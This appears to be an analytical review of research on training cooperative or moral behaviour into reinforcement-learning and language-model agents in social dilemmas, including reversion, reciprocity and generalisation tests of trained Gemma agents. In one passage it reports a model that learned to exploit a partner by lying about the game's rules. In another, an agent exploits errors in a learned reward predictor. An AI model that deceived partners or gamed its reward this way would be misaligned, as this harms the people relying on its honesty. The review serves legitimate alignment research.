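### How long an experimenter has to wait

An agent can take so long to revert that its cooperation looks permanent. For example, a Q-learner trained on the deontological reward with a partner who always cooperates ends the moral phase with an estimate of 0 for cooperation and −3 for defection. When the game's points replace the moral reward, the estimate for cooperation soon climbs towards 30 (at a discount factor of 0.9), because the agent cooperates in nearly every round. The estimate for defection changes only when the agent defects at random.

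Suppose that each correction closes a tenth of the gap and that one move in 40 is a random defection. The agent then needs roughly 36 such defections, over about 1,400 rounds, before its estimate for defection exceeds its estimate for cooperation. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would report that the cooperation had lasted, even though defection had been the better move throughout.

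The utilitarian reward can mislead in the other direction. Against tit-for-tat, a Q-learner trained on it values cooperation at 60 and a single defection at 56.2. Under the game reward the correct values are 30 and 28.3, so cooperation is still better. But the agent updates only the estimate for the move it makes, so its value for cooperation soon falls below the outdated 56.2 for defection. The agent then defects until it has corrected that estimate too. Defection shortly after the switch therefore does not prove that the agent will settle on it.

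### Rewards that never change the best policy

Some added rewards are safe to withdraw because they leave the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell described such a family in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ it receives an extra

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus gains a bonus for entering a promising state and loses it later. Suppose mutual cooperation has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent gains 9 points when it enters mutual cooperation, loses 1 point for each further round there (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1), and loses 10 points when it leaves. If it leaves after one round, the loss of 10 is worth 9 at the time of entry and cancels the bonus. If it stays forever, the discounted losses of 1 point a round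 also add up to 9. The terms cancel along any path, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies can't change.

Peysakhovich and Lerer classify the social reward used by Babes and colleagues as potential-based. This is consistent with how the agents behaved: they learned faster with the extra reward but still defected against an unconditional cooperator.

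Designers of a moral reward usually want it to change the ranking of policies. Against an unconditional cooperator, at a discount factor of 0.9, steady defection earns 40 game points in total and steady cooperation earns 30. Adding the 3-point penalty to the game points takes 30 points from steady defection and none from steady cooperation. Defection is then worth 10, so cooperation becomes the best policy. No potential could do this, because it would take the same amount from both.

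Removing a shaping reward doesn't change the best policy, but a shaping reward also can't make steady cooperation the best policy against a partner who never retaliates. The moral penalty can, but only while it stays above 1 point. Phasing it out slowly from 3 points would therefore only delay the point at which cooperation stops being the best policy.

### Letting the agent keep a copy of the reward

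An agent could instead learn to predict the moral reward and go on rewarding itself after the real one ends. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built such an agent as a model of how children keep their caregivers' values when no caregiver is present. The agent's total reward is

U = Rₑ + P · Rₛ + (1 − P) · Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the agent's own prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. A separate neural network makes the prediction from the current state and action. It learns from stored examples of the caregiver's rewards, balanced so that the rare positive ones aren't heavily outnumbered by zeros.

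In the basic task, the agent had 20 steps to reach a green square on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 points for reaching the square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary PPO agent soon stopped reaching the square, as expected from the best-response argument, because only the penalty for moving remained. The agent with the learned reward performed as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

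Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also compared frozen agents with agents that kept learning, after training them on grids with one obstacle and moving them to grids with five. A frozen agent coped to some extent. An agent that kept learning from its predicted reward did significantly better, and did not differ significantly from an agent that received the caregiver's true rewards on the new grids. With only ten runs, the comparison with the true-reward agent could have missed a modest difference. Freezing prevents reversion, but it also prevents the agent from learning to pursue the same goal in a harder setting.

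In the experiment closest to moral conduct, another player could reach its goal only if the learning agent moved a boulder out of the way. The caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached the goal. After the caregiver left, the ordinary agent stopped helping, but the agent with the learned reward kept helping, including on grids it had not seen.

The method fails if the reward predictor is inaccurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predictor on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted rewards rose after the caregiver left, but the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had learned to move in loops that the predictor wrongly scored as good.

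The agent in these tasks also had little to gain by not helping. It saved only a few steps, whereas an exploiter in the prisoner's dilemma gains a point every round. To keep cooperation the best policy against a partner who never retaliates, a copied penalty would have to be larger than that point. A predictor could therefore reduce the 3-point penalty to 1.5 and still be good enough, but not to 0.8.

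Even a perfect copy would not make cooperation persist without a moral reward, because the copy is itself a moral reward. The agent receives it only while the training code adds Rᵢ to the total. Later training the same policy on game points alone would remove it, leaving the agent in the same position as the one whose caregiver had left.

### When the payoffs change and the moral reward does not

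A moral reward can also become too weak while it is still in place. If someone multiplies all the game's payoffs by c, betraying a cooperator gains c points instead of 1, so a fixed 3-point penalty outweighs the gain only while c is below 3. The utilitarian reward scales with the payoffs because it consists of game points, and its advantage for cooperation grows from 2 to 2c. The threshold of 1/3 against tit-for-tat stays the same, since the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation grow by the same factor.

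*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that reward and penalize one another. In an earlier method, MATE, the agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. A token must be worth at least 1 point to secure cooperation with the standard payoffs, and 10 if the payoffs grow tenfold.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, does not use a fixed value that rewards could outgrow. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its partner. The partner subtracts this number from its own average reward and returns the difference. The sender then adds the difference to its reward, and the partner subtracts it from its own. If one player keeps defecting while the other cooperates, the defector's 4 points and the cooperator's 0 are swapped. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator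 and 4 instead of 1 against a defector, so it is the better move in both cases.

Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in games about collecting coins and harvesting apples, with 20 runs of 4,000 training epochs each. In different tests, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2 per cent of it, rose in steps from a level ten times as high, or oscillated. Under DRIVE, the first three patterns had no significant effect on cooperation, and the oscillation caused brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. Under MATE, cooperation held up only when the rewards grew steadily, and only in the harvesting game. In every other case it fell, sometimes below the level of agents with no incentives.

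DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false one could penalize an agent that had done nothing wrong. It also depends on agents continuing the exchange. Altmann and colleagues did not switch it off in their experiments, but by their analysis the original payoffs would return if every agent stopped taking part, and mutual defection could again become an equilibrium.

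## Partners that exploit, punish or reciprocate

The benefit of cooperating depends on the partner, and a partner that is also learning adapts to how the agent plays. If the agent always cooperates, a partner that learns from its own points can discover that defecting earns 4 points a round instead of 3. Once the partner defects, the agent gets 0 points a round for cooperating and could get 1 for defecting, and valuing future points gives it no reason to keep cooperating. When the agent learns from game points again, it therefore has reason to return to defection, even if it is far-sighted enough to have kept cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner.

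While a moral reward is still in force, the effect of these losses depends on how that reward is calculated. The utilitarian reward favours cooperating even with an exploiter, whereas the game reward plus the deontological penalty favours retaliating.

The table gives long-run points per round under the standard payoffs, with the agent's points first. The random player cooperates half the time. The averages leave out the opening round, in which tit-for-tat gets 0 instead of 1 against a defector.

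| Agent's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional defector | Against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat earn the same score against a tit-for-tat partner. An agent that meets only cooperative partners during retraining could therefore stop being ready to retaliate and drift into unconditional cooperation without lowering its score. The change would become visible only when the agent met an exploitative partner.

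### Training a new learner against a fixed partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested how different partners affect a selfish learner's behaviour. (They credit Babes and colleagues with earlier "leader" agents that induced "followers" to cooperate.) In their game, Coins, two players collect coins on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour.

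No single move in Coins counts as defection, so an agent can't reciprocate by copying its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish policy on each player's own points and a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' points. Their reciprocating agent starts with the cooperative policy. When the partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the game with and without the departure and adds the partner's gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

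In a tournament, defecting against the unconditional cooperator earned a partner an average of 109 points a game, compared with 68 for cooperating. Against the reciprocating agent, defecting earned an average of 32, compared with 65 for cooperating. Reciprocating only partly protected the agent, which averaged −14 against a defector, compared with −56 for the unconditional cooperator.

Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy and trained a new learner against it. Learners paired with pure cooperators learned to exploit them. Those paired with selfish players also learned to take every coin, though much more slowly. Learners paired with the reciprocating agent learned to cooperate, which earned both players more.

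These learners had no exploitative strategy to overcome. A settled defector, which seldom tries cooperating, might take much longer to change.

Letting two learners retaliate isn't enough to make them cooperate reliably either. In a separate test on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Lerer and Peysakhovich let both players base their moves on the previous round and started them from mutual cooperation. The players learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round, so the game was no longer a dilemma.

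### Language models trained on their own points or on the sum

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* extends these comparisons to language models, using three games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma, with 5 points instead of 4 for betraying a cooperator. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that may be worth more to one than to the other. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages before stating how many coins they want. Both do best over time by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them all.

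In ordinary multi-agent training, each model played against a copy of itself and was trained with GRPO, using its own points as the reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher average reward than greedy play earns, then fell to that level. The models lost whatever cooperative habits they had from earlier training.

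The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the sum of both players' points, which is the same as the utilitarian reward. The table shows the Trust-and-Split results for these cooperative models, the greedy models, and models trained with a third method, Advantage Alignment. Each cell gives the average points per round, with the agent's points first.

| Agent's training | With a copy of itself | Against a summed-reward cooperator | Against a greedy defector |
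|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Summed points | 49.9, 49.9 | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6, 41.6 | 44.9, 37.1 | 26.2, 30.0 |

When both players had trained on summed rewards, they achieved nearly the best possible result. But a greedy partner lowered the cooperator's score by 32.4 points a round while gaining only 0.7 more than it could have earned by cooperating. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the partner earned 7.1 points more by cooperating than by defecting.

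### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Advantage Alignment leaves the game's rewards as they are and changes how much credit each move receives in training. The calculation starts from a move's advantage, meaning how much better the game went from that point than it usually does. To estimate this, the researchers ran several games with the same random events and subtracted the average result of the other games from the result of this one. They did so for both players. The credit for the agent's move in round t is then

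Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

Aₜ is the agent's advantage and Bₜ is its partner's. The sum runs over the earlier rounds k and gives recent ones more weight. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose that β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent's only earlier advantage was −2, in the previous round, because its partner defected. The sum is then −1.8. If the agent retaliates and gives the partner an advantage of −3, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = 2.43, so training reinforces the retaliation. If the agent's earlier advantage had been +2, the term would have been −2.43 for the same harmful move and +2.43 for a move that gave the partner an advantage of +3. Over many games, the agent learns to help partners when its own earlier advantages have been mostly positive and to hurt them when they have been mostly negative, so a partner earns more reward by treating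 the agent well.

Without the added term (β = 0), every run ended in greedy play, and the average reward in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.0 instead of 2.96. Too large a β also caused trouble, because agents could raise the product by making their own advantages negative. The agent also played some of its training games against earlier versions of itself. Without these games, the average reward in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about the level of greedy play.

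In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to defectors before switching to defection. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against defectors, who earned 86.5. Unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 against the same defectors, who earned 141.7.

The researchers then froze these agents and trained new models to earn as much as possible against them. The new models learned to cooperate. But a model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, began to exploit its partner in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which.

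Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight runs settled into greedy play in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent does not. The results show that the reciprocating agents can keep a partner cooperative, but the researchers did not test whether the agents would remain ready to retaliate after further training on ordinary game points.

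### Reciprocating without seeing the partner's rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need for the partner's rewards. Their agent predicts its partner's response to each possible move, then uses its own value estimates with the roles reversed to judge how good the outcome would be for the partner:

Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

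Here a is the agent's move, b is the partner's, b̂ is the predicted response, and α is the weight on the partner's estimated benefit. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a policy that harms the partner. The agent cooperates until its partner's moves have reduced its reward by more than a set amount. It then follows the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps before cooperating again.

Morri and colleagues used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. When the agent could only cooperate, an ordinary PPO learner exploited it. The agent averaged 0.7 points and the learner 3.7, which is consistent with the learner defecting about three-quarters of the time. When the agent could switch between its two policies, the pair earned a combined 5.99 points a round out of a possible 6, whether the agent was frozen or still learning. Two PPO learners paired with each other earned a combined total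 of only 2.

The method worked less well where the players mainly had to coordinate. In CleanUp-Lite, players pick apples that grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. A PPO learner paired with an agent that only cooperated averaged 18 points combined, compared with 16 when the agent could switch and 14 for two PPO learners. Results varied enough between runs that this ordering is uncertain.

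An agent that is still learning can also lose its reciprocity. Zhou and colleagues built agents called Reciprocators, which receive an extra reward for returning help and harm. Each one keeps a running balance of how much its partner's moves have raised or lowered its expected return, minus how much its own moves have raised or lowered the partner's. Its extra reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its current move on the partner.

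In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, where all payoffs were losses, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and an ordinary learner paired with it averaged −1.06. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each. In a version where the agents learned from sampled games, however, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. It measured its partner's influence against what the partner usually did, so it eventually measured no influence from a partner that reliably cooperated. The extra reward then faded, though the designers never switched it off. The game's points became the main incentive, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. As the partner defected more often, the extra reward returned and cooperation recovered.

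How fast the partners learn may also matter. In simulations of populations, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that cooperation always recovered from random disturbances when the agents learned at different speeds, but never when they all learned at the same speed. The slower learners kept cooperating long enough to help draw the others back to cooperation.

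### When retaliation makes cooperation worse

Retaliation can also turn one lapse into a lasting breakdown, as when two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example in language models that had received general training, with no moral reward for playing games. The study compared seven model families after pretraining, after training on demonstrations, and after further tuning on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, and the models also made single decisions with no history.

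The final stage of tuning raised average cooperation in some single decisions but not in the corresponding repeated games. The figures below show how much more the tuned models cooperated than their demonstration-trained predecessors, in percentage points.

| Game | Single decision | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pool | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
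| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | −1.7 | −4.2 |

Results varied widely around these averages between model families, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the repeated shared-pool game. The volunteering game was the only one in which the tuned models' relative cooperation fell in all seven families when play was repeated.

Cooperation also fell when models could see up to 40 previous rounds instead of two. The drop was 1.2 points after pretraining, 8.1 after demonstrations and 10.9 after further tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may stop cooperating after a partner defects and then fail to resume, so that each gives the other more reason not to cooperate.

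Some of this withdrawal serves no strategic purpose, because retaliating in a final round can't improve anyone's later behaviour. In the shared-pool game, the demonstration-trained models contributed 15.7 points less on average when they could see past records, even when the prompt said that the current round was the last. The further-tuned models contributed 12.0 points less, though again the families differed widely. A retrained agent therefore needs to be able to return to cooperation as well as be ready to punish, and a test with single decisions wouldn't show whether it can do either.

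### Is retaliation moral conduct?

An agent that punishes defectors to protect its score has arguably learned strategy rather than morality. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat lowers the players' combined points from 4 a round to 2, so it earns less utilitarian reward than an agent that accepts exploitation. The deontological penalty doesn't apply here.

The argument for retaliation is that it keeps further training from eliminating cooperation. Zhou and colleagues point out that agents that only adopt kinder goals cannot restrain selfish partners. If the partner can learn, retaliation can even lead to a higher combined payoff, which is the utilitarian measure. In the experiment by Morri and colleagues, the agent that only cooperated and its exploiter together earned about 4.4 points a round, while the agent that could retaliate and its partner together earned 5.99.

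This defence doesn't work when the partner cannot change. Punishing a fixed defector protects the agent's own points but reduces the pair's total. Punishing a random player also lowers the total, from 5 to 4 points a round, and the player learns nothing from it.

Agents that reciprocate may still exploit partners who never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 134 points against unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. This partial exploitation is a milder form of the behavior that moral retraining is meant to stop. Adding a penalty for defecting against cooperators to the game's own points addresses both problems in principle, since it penalizes exploitation and still leaves the agent a reason to retaliate. However, Tennant and colleagues tried that combination only on models trained with it from the start.

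## Tests with new labels, layouts and payoffs

An agent that cooperates at the end of moral training may have learned to avoid defecting against partners who cooperate, to raise the joint score, to copy its partner's last move, or just to answer "action1". All four habits produce the same moves once both players are cooperating in the training game. To tell these habits apart, Tennant and colleagues tested their trained Gemma agents on new games and reworded prompts, with the weights frozen.

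In the main tests, each agent played ten episodes of five moves in every game, against a partner that moved at random. Each episode began with a random pair of previous moves. With five training runs per reward, this gives 250 moves for each reward in each game, but from only five separately trained models. A random partner shows how an agent responds to cooperation and defection better than a tit-for-tat partner does, because an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat hardly ever meets a defection.

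The agents also had to use new labels, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. They played about the same as with the old labels, which rules out the explanation that they had only memorised "action1" as the right answer. But as in training, the cooperative label has the lower number and comes first in the payoff table, so an agent could still succeed by choosing whichever label comes first.

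Gemma might have favoured "action2", the label for defection, from the start. To test this, Tennant and colleagues trained a selfish agent with the labels swapped, so that "action1" meant defection. It still learned to defect nearly 100 per cent of the time, which means the reward caused the defection rather than a preference for the label. They report this control only for the game reward, so an initial bias towards "action1" could still have made cooperation easier for the moral agents to learn.

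### Four new games

The prompts for the new games differ from the original only in the numbers in the table. The agent's points come first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

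In the Stag Hunt, both players do best when they both cooperate. In this version of Chicken, the joint score is highest when exactly one player defects. Bach or Stravinsky represents two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In Defective Coordination, both players do best when they both defect.

The agent sees only "action3" and "action4", which the researchers call "cooperate" and "defect". These names can be misleading outside the prisoner's dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither move betrays anyone, and "cooperating" means choosing the concert the agent prefers. In Defective Coordination, "defecting" is the helpful move.

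The example prompts printed in the paper contain what looks like a mistake. In each one, the agent reads that it last played "action4", that its partner played "action3", and that it got 4 points while the partner got 0. Those points are correct for the prisoner's dilemma, but the same moves give 3 and 0 in the Stag Hunt, 4 and 1 in Chicken, and 0 to both players in the other two games. The error may be only in the printed examples. If the test program also used the wrong points, the agents saw the old game's payoffs alongside the new ones, which may have made them less likely to adapt.

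### Moral regret

Tennant and colleagues scored the agents by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the agent obtained, so a perfect agent scores zero.

The deontological reward consists only of penalties, so the highest available reward is 0. Suppose that in three of five rounds the partner has just cooperated. An agent that defects throughout gets three penalties of 3 points, so its reward is −9 and its regret is 9. An agent that defects only after its partner defects has a regret of 0, and so does an agent that never defects.

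Under the utilitarian reward, regret in Defective Coordination, for example, is measured against the highest joint payoff, which is 8 points a round. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, an agent that always cooperates produces a joint payoff of 2 in half of the rounds and 0 in the others, so its average is 1 and its regret is 7. An agent that always defects produces 0 in half of the rounds and 8 in the others, so its average is 4 and its regret is also 4. Because the games have different maximums, Tennant and colleagues put the figures on a common scale. As a share of the maximum, regret in this example is 87.5 per cent for the agent that always cooperates and 50 per cent for the one that always defects.

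No agent could expect to average more than 4 here, because it can't predict a random partner's next move from the prompt. Some of the regret therefore comes from the partner and would remain even if the agent played perfectly. The table gives the expected joint payoff per round for three simple strategies against a random partner, calculated from the payoffs rather than measured in tests.

| Game | Highest joint payoff | Always cooperate | Copy the partner's last move | Always defect |
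|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Always cooperating maximises the pair's joint payoff in the first three games, and no strategy does better in Bach or Stravinsky. An agent that maximises the joint payoff could therefore play all four games identically to one that cooperates regardless of the payoffs, and only Defective Coordination distinguishes them.

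### The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate, not to maximise

The agent trained on the utilitarian reward essentially always cooperated, regardless of its partner's last move or the payoffs. It cooperated even in Defective Coordination, where its training reward would have favoured defection. So it had learned to cooperate, or to choose the first label, rather than to maximise the joint payoff.

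Against a random partner in Defective Coordination, each player averages 0.5 points a round when the agent cooperates and 2 when it defects. The agent's choice was worse for both players, so generosity doesn't explain the failure.

Regret across the games fits the same account. Tennant and colleagues found lower utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and higher regret in the other three games, and the utilitarian agent did especially badly in Defective Coordination. An agent that cooperated without using the payoff table would produce this order. Its regret would be 10 per cent of the maximum in Chicken, 17 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 31 per cent in the Stag Hunt, 50 per cent in Bach or Stravinsky and 87.5 per cent in Defective Coordination. The higher regret in the Stag Hunt is therefore not evidence of poor generalisation, since the agent was already making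 the best available move, and the low regret in Chicken is equally weak evidence of good generalisation.

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations for the agent's behaviour. It trained only on a game where mutual cooperation is best, so it may have acquired a bias towards cooperation unrelated to the goal. Or it may have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account. The first explanation fits better. A random partner's previous move carries no information about the next one, so an agent that ignored it could still have played Defective Coordination optimally by always defecting. In the training game, cooperating and maximising the joint payoff always require the same move, so the agent could not have learned the difference from its rewards. It might learn the difference by training on a wider range of games. *Pedagogical Games* reports that transfer to dissimilar environments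 depends on which games the training used.

### The deontological agent responded to its partner

In all five games, the agent trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, but it mostly defected against a partner who had just defected. Its choice depended on what its partner had done, even with labels it had never seen in training, so it was not just choosing the first label every time.

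During training against tit-for-tat, the same agent had seemed to prefer cooperation in general. It seldom met a partner who had just defected, and when it did, the reward favoured neither move. Training had therefore taught the agent little about how to respond to a defection, and the random partner defected about half the time.

However, an agent can respond to its partner without using the payoffs. An agent that repeated its partner's last label would pass this test with any pair of labels. The deontological score can't distinguish such an agent from one that follows the rule for the right reason, or either of them from an unconditional cooperator. Indeed, the utilitarian agent did about as well on deontological regret as the deontological agent.

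In a blog post about the work, Tennant and colleagues write that deontological morality generalised better than utilitarian morality across the four new games. The comparison isn't quite fair to the utilitarian agent. The deontological rule forbids the same move in the same circumstances in every game, so an agent can obey it without using the payoffs. The utilitarian goal requires a different move in Defective Coordination, and an agent has to use the payoffs to find it.

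A rule that works without the payoffs is arguably more useful, since real agents often don't know what an outcome is worth to other people. Tennant and colleagues similarly note that designers can compute the deontological penalty during training without knowing the partner's points. But the rule also applies where it no longer makes sense. In Defective Coordination, it penalizes the agent for making the helpful move after its partner has "cooperated". Even so, an agent that copies its partner earns a joint 2.5 points a round in that game, compared with 1 for an agent that always cooperates. The deontological agent roughly copied its partner, so it probably did better there by the utilitarian measure than the agent trained on that measure.

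### The retrained agents

Tennant and colleagues report that the retrained agents played similarly to agents given the moral reward from the start, so their improvement extended beyond the old labels and the tit-for-tat partner.

"Similarly" needs some qualification, because the paper also reports larger moral regret for models trained on anything other than a purely deontological or purely utilitarian reward, which, taken literally, includes the retrained agents. Both statements can be true if the retrained agents were somewhat less cooperative but followed the same general pattern. With five models per reward, the tests could detect a large difference between the two groups but might easily miss a modest one.

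If the agent retrained on the utilitarian reward did play like its counterpart, it would have made the same mistake of cooperating in Defective Coordination. Retraining would then have replaced a habit of defecting with a habit of cooperating. That is still an improvement in the prisoner's dilemma, but a smaller change than adopting the pair's interests as a goal.

### Swapped names

Tennant and colleagues next went back to the training labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperation and "action1" meant defection. The payoff table reflected the swap, so an agent that used the table to decide would have switched labels and cooperated or defected as before.

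The agents mostly kept choosing the labels they had learned. The selfish agent had learned to answer "action2", so it now appeared very moral, with low regret. The agents trained on moral rewards appeared worse than before. An agent that had only learned to answer "action1" would have become an exploiter without any change to its weights, earning 4 points whenever its partner cooperated.

Copying is unlikely to fully explain the deontological agent's behavior, at least with the familiar labels. Swapping the names would not affect an agent that repeats its partner's last label, since it would still match cooperation with cooperation. But the more prosocial agents as a group did worse after the swap.

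This test is hard because training had rewarded or penalized particular answers thousands of times, and a strong habit can hide an ability that shows up in other conditions. A person who has driven for years in one country may look the wrong way when crossing a road in another, despite knowing the rules. Tests with new labels avoid this interference, so the next result is more damaging.

### Reordered tables

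Using the new labels, Tennant and colleagues swapped the payoff table's columns, its rows, or both, while keeping the meaning of each label. The information in the table stayed the same, so none of these swaps should affect an agent that uses the table.

Most agents behaved similarly when only the rows or only the columns of the table moved. When both moved, the selfish agent chose "action3", the cooperative label, as often as it had previously chosen "action4", so it appeared more cooperative than the deontological and utilitarian agents. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had attached meaning to the relative order of the labels.

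Row position alone can't explain this, because swapping only the rows also moved the cooperative label to the bottom, where the defecting label used to be, and had no comparable effect. In training, the defecting label came second in the column headings, was in the bottom row and had the higher number. The following table compares these three simple cues, which the selfish agent might have picked up.

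| Layout | Second column heading | Bottom row | Higher number | Selfish agent's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | action4 | action4 | action4 | action4 (defect) |
| Columns swapped | action3 | action4 | action4 | action4 (defect) |
| Rows swapped | action4 | action3 | action4 | action4 (defect) |
| Both swapped | action3 | action3 | action4 | action3 (cooperate) |

In every layout, the agent chose the label that at least two of the three cues favour. This majority rule is only one possible explanation, and nobody has looked inside the network to check it. The third cue could be the points rather than the higher number, because the points also favour "action4" in every row of the table. The selfish agent may have made some use of the payoffs, but if so, the layout outweighed them when the two conflicted.

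Together with the name swap, this explains why the main test results looked so good. The agents' choices followed the old labels when those were present, but with new labels the selfish agent's choices followed the arrangement of the table. The main tests changed the labels but kept the arrangement, so they could not reveal that the selfish agent relied on it.

### Payoffs in prose, and prompts without payoffs

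Another set of prompts changed how the game was described. The first replaced the table with four sentences, each giving the points for one pair of moves, and changed the partner from "another agent A" to "a friend". The trained agents chose much as they had with the table, despite the new labels, so their behaviour didn't depend on a grid of numbers. It could still have depended on the order of the outcomes, because the sentences begin with both players choosing "action3" and end with both choosing "action4".

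The second prompt was a story about two flatmates and contained no numbers. "Action3" meant cleaning the flat and "action4" meant waiting for the other person to clean it. If both cleaned, the work was quicker and the flat cleanest. If only one did, the other got a clean flat without doing any work. The third prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and included an instruction to assume the traditional payoffs.

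With both of these prompts, the agents' choices moved closer to random, though the selfish agent still leaned towards defection and the deontological and utilitarian agents towards cooperation. The flat-cleaning result is more informative because the story explains what each label means and cleaning is clearly the considerate choice. If the agents had learned a general aversion to exploiting people who cooperate, this should have been an easy case, but they showed only a weak tendency in that direction.

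The result from the prompt that names the prisoner's dilemma is hard to use because the prompt does not connect "action3" or "action4" with cooperation or defection. There is therefore no correct answer, and near-random choices do not indicate failure. Any preference for "action3" must come from a cue such as the order or the numbers of the labels. The prompt also leaves out the partner's last move, so an agent could not apply the deontological rule even if it guessed what the labels meant.

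Untrained Gemma would be a useful comparison, but it seldom answers the game prompts with a permitted label. Tennant and colleagues tried instructing it to follow deontological or utilitarian values, but it gave permitted labels just as rarely, so they could not compare moral training with a simple moral instruction. The untrained model gave permitted labels more often in the flat-cleaning story, perhaps because textbooks often explain the dilemma with similar everyday examples. The trained agents' choices in that story may therefore partly reflect what Gemma had learned before it was trained on the games.

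### Prompts with nothing at stake

The last three prompts had no payoffs or story. The first contained only an instruction to choose "action3" or "action4". The second added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the third also gave that agent's last move. The first two contain no information that a moral principle could apply to, so any consistent preference must come from the labels.

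When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the trained models answered with one of the labels more than 80 per cent of the time, and the deontological agent strongly favoured the label in the cooperative position. Tennant and colleagues consider whether the model extended its moral values to anything described as a game or learned to choose the label with the lower number. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since these games have no consequences for anyone.

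The paper uses the third prompt to test reciprocity, meaning whether an agent repeats its partner's last move. The deontological agent, the utilitarian agent and the agent retrained on the utilitarian reward matched cooperation more often than chance. The selfish agent, the agent trained on the combined reward and the agent retrained on the deontological reward matched defection more often than chance. But an agent that always answers "action3" (cooperate) or always answers "action4" (defect) would also match one of the two moves every time. Evidence of reciprocity would require an agent to match both moves more often than chance, and the paper does not describe any of the six as doing so.

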